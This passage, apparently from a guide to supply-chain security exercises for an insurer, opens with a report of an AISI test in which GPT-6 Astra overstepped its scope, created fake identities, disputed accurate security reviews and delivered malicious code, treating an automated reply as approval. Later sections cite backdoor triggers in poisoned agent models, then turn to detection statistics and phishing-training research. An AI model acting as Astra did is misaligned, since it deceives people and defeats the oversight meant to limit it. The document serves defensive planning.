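According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

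These rates don't apply directly to an ordinary exercise. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model was given a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, which may have pushed it towards unusual methods. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results.

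But the insurer can't rely on a low rate either, because agents are most useful when they run many times. If an agent left its scope in 1% of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 70 runs would be about 50%.

Clearer instructions may help, but they are not enough. After reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic thought its model would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI later told GPT-6 Astra that only the listed local systems were in scope. Help Net Security reports that the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Although the models differ, AISI's case is the more direct test because AISI changed the instructions.

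Asking the agent to seek permission didn't solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. In the insurer's exercise, an agent that asks to act outside the agreed scope should therefore pause until a named person answers, and silence should count as a refusal.

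None of the three tests above needs an AI agent, because a person can put the component in the mirror and the insurer's own systems do the rest. It would be safer to use an agent afterwards, to search copies of the logs for marks that the testers missed. If an agent does take part in a test, it should have no internet connection, no real credentials and no way to create outside accounts, and a person should be able to stop it at any time. The insurer should leave the model's normal safeguards on.

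## Measuring the result of an exercise

The insurer has to judge its defences from the marks, log entries and times that an exercise with a test component produces. A verdict such as "the attack succeeded" doesn't show which defence failed. The insurer learns more by following the component through each stage of the attack and counting at each one.

Suppose the testers use a text-formatting package that leaves a marker when a program imports it, and they watch 20 replica servers. The results in this table are invented.

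| Stage | What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was it admitted? | Servers that installed the test release | 8 of 20 |
| Did it run? | Servers with the release that left a mark | 7 of 8 |
| Could it have acted? | Servers where a malicious version could have read the keys and sent them out | 6 of 7 |
| Did anyone notice? | Of those, servers where staff found it within four hours | 2 of 6 |
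| Did staff remove it everywhere? | Servers with no copy left after the clean-up | 6 of 8 |

Because the test package is harmless, the testers have to work out the third result themselves. They check what the program that loaded the package could read and which outgoing connections the production firewall would allow. For a dataset, the second question is whether the model learned the planted behaviour.

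### The chance of undetected harm

The first four stages can be combined into one probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(undetected harm) = P(admitted) × P(runs | admitted) × P(acts | runs) × P(unnoticed | acts)

With the invented results, this is 8/20 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/6 = 4/20, or 20%. The testers could have got the same answer by counting the four servers where everything went wrong, but multiplying the factors lets the insurer change one and see how the result changes.

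| Change | Factor it affects | Chance of undetected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Pin the package on seven of the eight servers that installed the test release | Admitted: from 8/20 to 1/20 | 2.5% |
| Block most outgoing connections | Acts: from 6/7 to 1/7 | 3.3% |
| Find the package in time on twice as many servers | Unnoticed: from 4/6 to 2/6 | 10% |

Pinning helps most here because it reduces the chance at its stage to an eighth of its earlier value. For the public letters, pinning would only postpone the problem, because the insurer wants the new edition every quarter. If the chances at the four stages were 50%, 80%, 60% and 90% (also invented figures), the overall chance would be about 22%. A monthly report of approval rates by garage might help more, by reducing the chance at the last stage from 90% to 30% and the overall chance to about 7%.

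The formula leaves out removal. If staff find the package but miss a copy, the harm can continue after everyone thinks the incident is over. The insurer should therefore report removal, the last stage, separately and count 6 clean servers out of 8 as a failure.

### When one weakness affects several stages

The formula works only if each factor is measured using only components that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying results from separate tests can make the defences look better than they are.

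In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 recently uploaded models with a tool that runs each model and records its behaviour. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan detected 56% of these and ModelScan 29%. If the scanners' misses were independent, both would miss 31% (0.44 × 0.71), or about 13 models. But both scanners use blocklists, which can have the same gaps. If ModelScan detected only models that PickleScan also detected, the two together would miss 18. The true number of misses could be higher, because the 41 include only models that Ali and Case's own tool caught.

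Servers can share a weakness too. If all eight servers that installed the test release use the same build file, one missing version pin explains all eight results. The insurer should then treat the eight installs as one failure and count build files as well as servers.

### Time to detection, containment and a full list

The insurer should measure how long staff take to detect the problem, contain it and identify every affected system, counting from when the component arrives on the first server. Detection happens when a person or tool recognises that something is wrong, so an unread log entry doesn't count. Containment happens when the component can do no more damage because staff have isolated the servers and replaced the keys. Identification is complete when the staff's list of affected systems matches the testers' record. Containment can come before the list is complete if the insurer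 replaces every key that might be affected.

Measuring response time from the first alert would leave out much of the delay. According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM, the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the March upload, and quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later. In a similar attack on the Telnyx package, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes.

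PyPI's total for LiteLLM is 2 hours 32 minutes, while other accounts give 40 minutes. The download figures support PyPI's total. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, or 68,000 in 40 minutes. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack were unpinned and took the newest version. Such disagreements are a good reason for testers to record exactly which events start and stop each clock.

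A daily scan of the registry can miss a release like this. If a malicious release is public for 40 minutes at a random time of day, the chance that a daily scan runs during that time is 40/1,440, or about 3%. If it is public for 2 hours 32 minutes, the chance is about 11%. An hourly scan would catch the shorter release about two times in three, assuming it recognised the malware. A check at every download doesn't depend on how long the release stays public.

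A daily scan of the insurer's servers could still find an installed copy after PyPI has removed the release, but on average it would run 12 hours after the installation. In the October attack, someone was testing stolen cloud keys within about four and a half hours. A temporary build server, and the copy installed on it, may also be gone by the time the scan runs.

### A small chance repeated many times

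If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%. Testers who try the attack only once will probably record a pass, even though an attacker who can keep trying has a fair chance of success.

The calculation can be badly wrong when the attempts aren't independent. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the rare-string trigger worked in 1.8% of individual attempts by the largest models. If those attempts had been independent, about 44% of requests would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The main reason is probably that some requests produced the command repeatedly while most never did.

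The insurer's testers should therefore try many different claims instead of repeating the same one. An attacker who can vary the request may also have more than a 10.5% chance of success, because each new request is another opportunity to find one that works.

### No activation in 300 trials

As with the rechecked claims in the tabletop scenario, if testers see no harmful behaviour in 300 representative claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful behaviour in 300 claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 claims without harmful behaviour.

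This limit applies only to claims like the ones tested. If none of the 300 claims contains the garage's name, the test doesn't measure what the model does when the name appears. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never wrote the malicious command in response to 300 ordinary requests, but the largest wrote it in about half of attempts when a request contained the file-path trigger.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

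Düzgün's scan found five malicious GGUF models among 3,273,389 repositories. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless repositories would raise about 3,270 false alarms in a collection that size. Even if it caught all five malicious models, only about one alarm in 650 would be real.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common malicious files are. Ali and Case's 41 malicious models were among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face within about six weeks. The same imaginary scanner would raise about 105 false alarms on that collection, and if it caught all 41 malicious models, 28% of its alarms would be real.

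*MalTotal* (2026) reports a similar effect for a scanner that looks for malicious code on GitHub. The scanner flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 repositories, and 32.2% of those alarms were false, although the false alarms made up only about 0.4% of all the repositories. Another 487 flagged repositories were openly labeled as security tools, research or malware collections. That left 564 newly discovered malicious repositories, a little over a third of the alarms.

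False alarms are a much bigger problem for a hub than for the insurer. If the insurer checked 200 models a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false alarm every five years. The insurer could therefore use a stricter scanner than Hugging Face can, as long as the scanner didn't reject most harmless models.

Tampered components are unusually common in an exercise, so it gives a misleading picture of false alarms. In the model-repository test, the insurer should refuse two of the three versions. An employee who refused everything would catch both, but would also refuse the untouched original, which exposes the mistake. Testers should also count the ordinary components that staff wrongly block during the exercise.

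### What a pass or a failure justifies

A failure proves that a route is open. If the replica matches production and the test release got in through a missing pin, the insurer can add the pin without first calculating how likely an attack is. But one failure doesn't show how often real attackers would use the route, or that the employee who approved the component was careless.

A pass shows only that a particular control stopped a particular component on that occasion. Even after five passes in five independent builds, the control's failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The insurer can be more confident if it knows why the component didn't get in. A build log that shows pip installing version 2.4.0 because of the pin is better evidence than an empty log.

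Passing the test doesn't prove that a model's weights are clean. Reese and colleagues recommend continued monitoring for unusual behaviour after deployment. A reasonable report would identify the exact file tested and list the triggers and claims on which the model passed.

### Do repeated exercises improve detection?

There seems to be no published controlled study of whether simulated supply-chain attacks make an organisation better at detecting real ones. Research on tabletop exercises doesn't provide that evidence either. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail, but their survey is about teaching, and they still see room for research on how to assess participants. The closest good evidence comes from simulated phishing, in which employers send deceptive emails and train the employees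 who click.

The strongest study is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. Over eight months in 2023, the researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, who were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Trained employees had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. After the first month, 9.7% of all employees had clicked at least once, and by the end 56% had.

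*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) reports a much better result. During 2024, more than 13,000 emails were sent to over 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the training programme covered the whole workforce, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The share of recipients fooled also ranged from zero to 36% depending on the email, so part of the improvement could be explained by later emails being easier to spot.

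Compulsory training may still explain some of the difference between the two studies. In San Diego, employees could close the training page, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, although they may have been more careful to begin with. A randomised trial of compulsory training would help settle the question.

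*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of the employees who clicked in one test, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap came from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that used an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect. The study wasn't randomised, so these estimates depend on its statistical adjustments.

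Phishing studies are only a rough guide to supply-chain exercises because they test how people react to email, while a build server can install a malicious package without anyone making a decision. Still, the San Diego result is a reason not to expect much from awareness alone. A corrected version pin or a new firewall rule keeps working even if everyone forgets the exercise, so finding technical faults and confirming they are fixed is a better reason to repeat exercises than training people to be suspicious.

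### Comparing exercises over time

Raw pass rates can change because the test changed. In the San Diego trial, an email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An organisation that sent the vacation email first and the password email later would see its pass rate rise sharply even if its employees had learned nothing. A supply-chain exercise has the same problem if the first test release arrives as an ordinary update and the next comes from an obviously unfamiliar account.

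The insurer can measure change by repeating one test with the same route, permissions and starting point each time, and can look for other weaknesses by adding a new test alongside it. Each report should also record whether staff knew about the exercise and who was on duty.

Small differences between exercises mean little. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in failure rates. The insurer might run four exercises a year, so an improvement from two passes to three could easily be luck. It can draw firmer conclusions by checking for specific changes, such as whether a build that failed the exercise in March now rejects the same release.

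Staff who know about a test can distort the result without meaning to cheat. They may postpone builds that week, read logs they normally ignore or search for the exercise's name. Tóth and colleagues excluded the security department and others who knew what the emails would contain. They also randomly assigned employees to 30 groups, partly to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other.

The insurer's control team should keep the date and the component's name secret and change the name for each exercise. Otherwise, a data team that once found letters about Quillfeather Lane may search for that street and miss a new one. After the exercise, the testers should ask how staff found the component. If an engineer recognised it from the last exercise, the insurer still doesn't know whether its normal checks would have worked.
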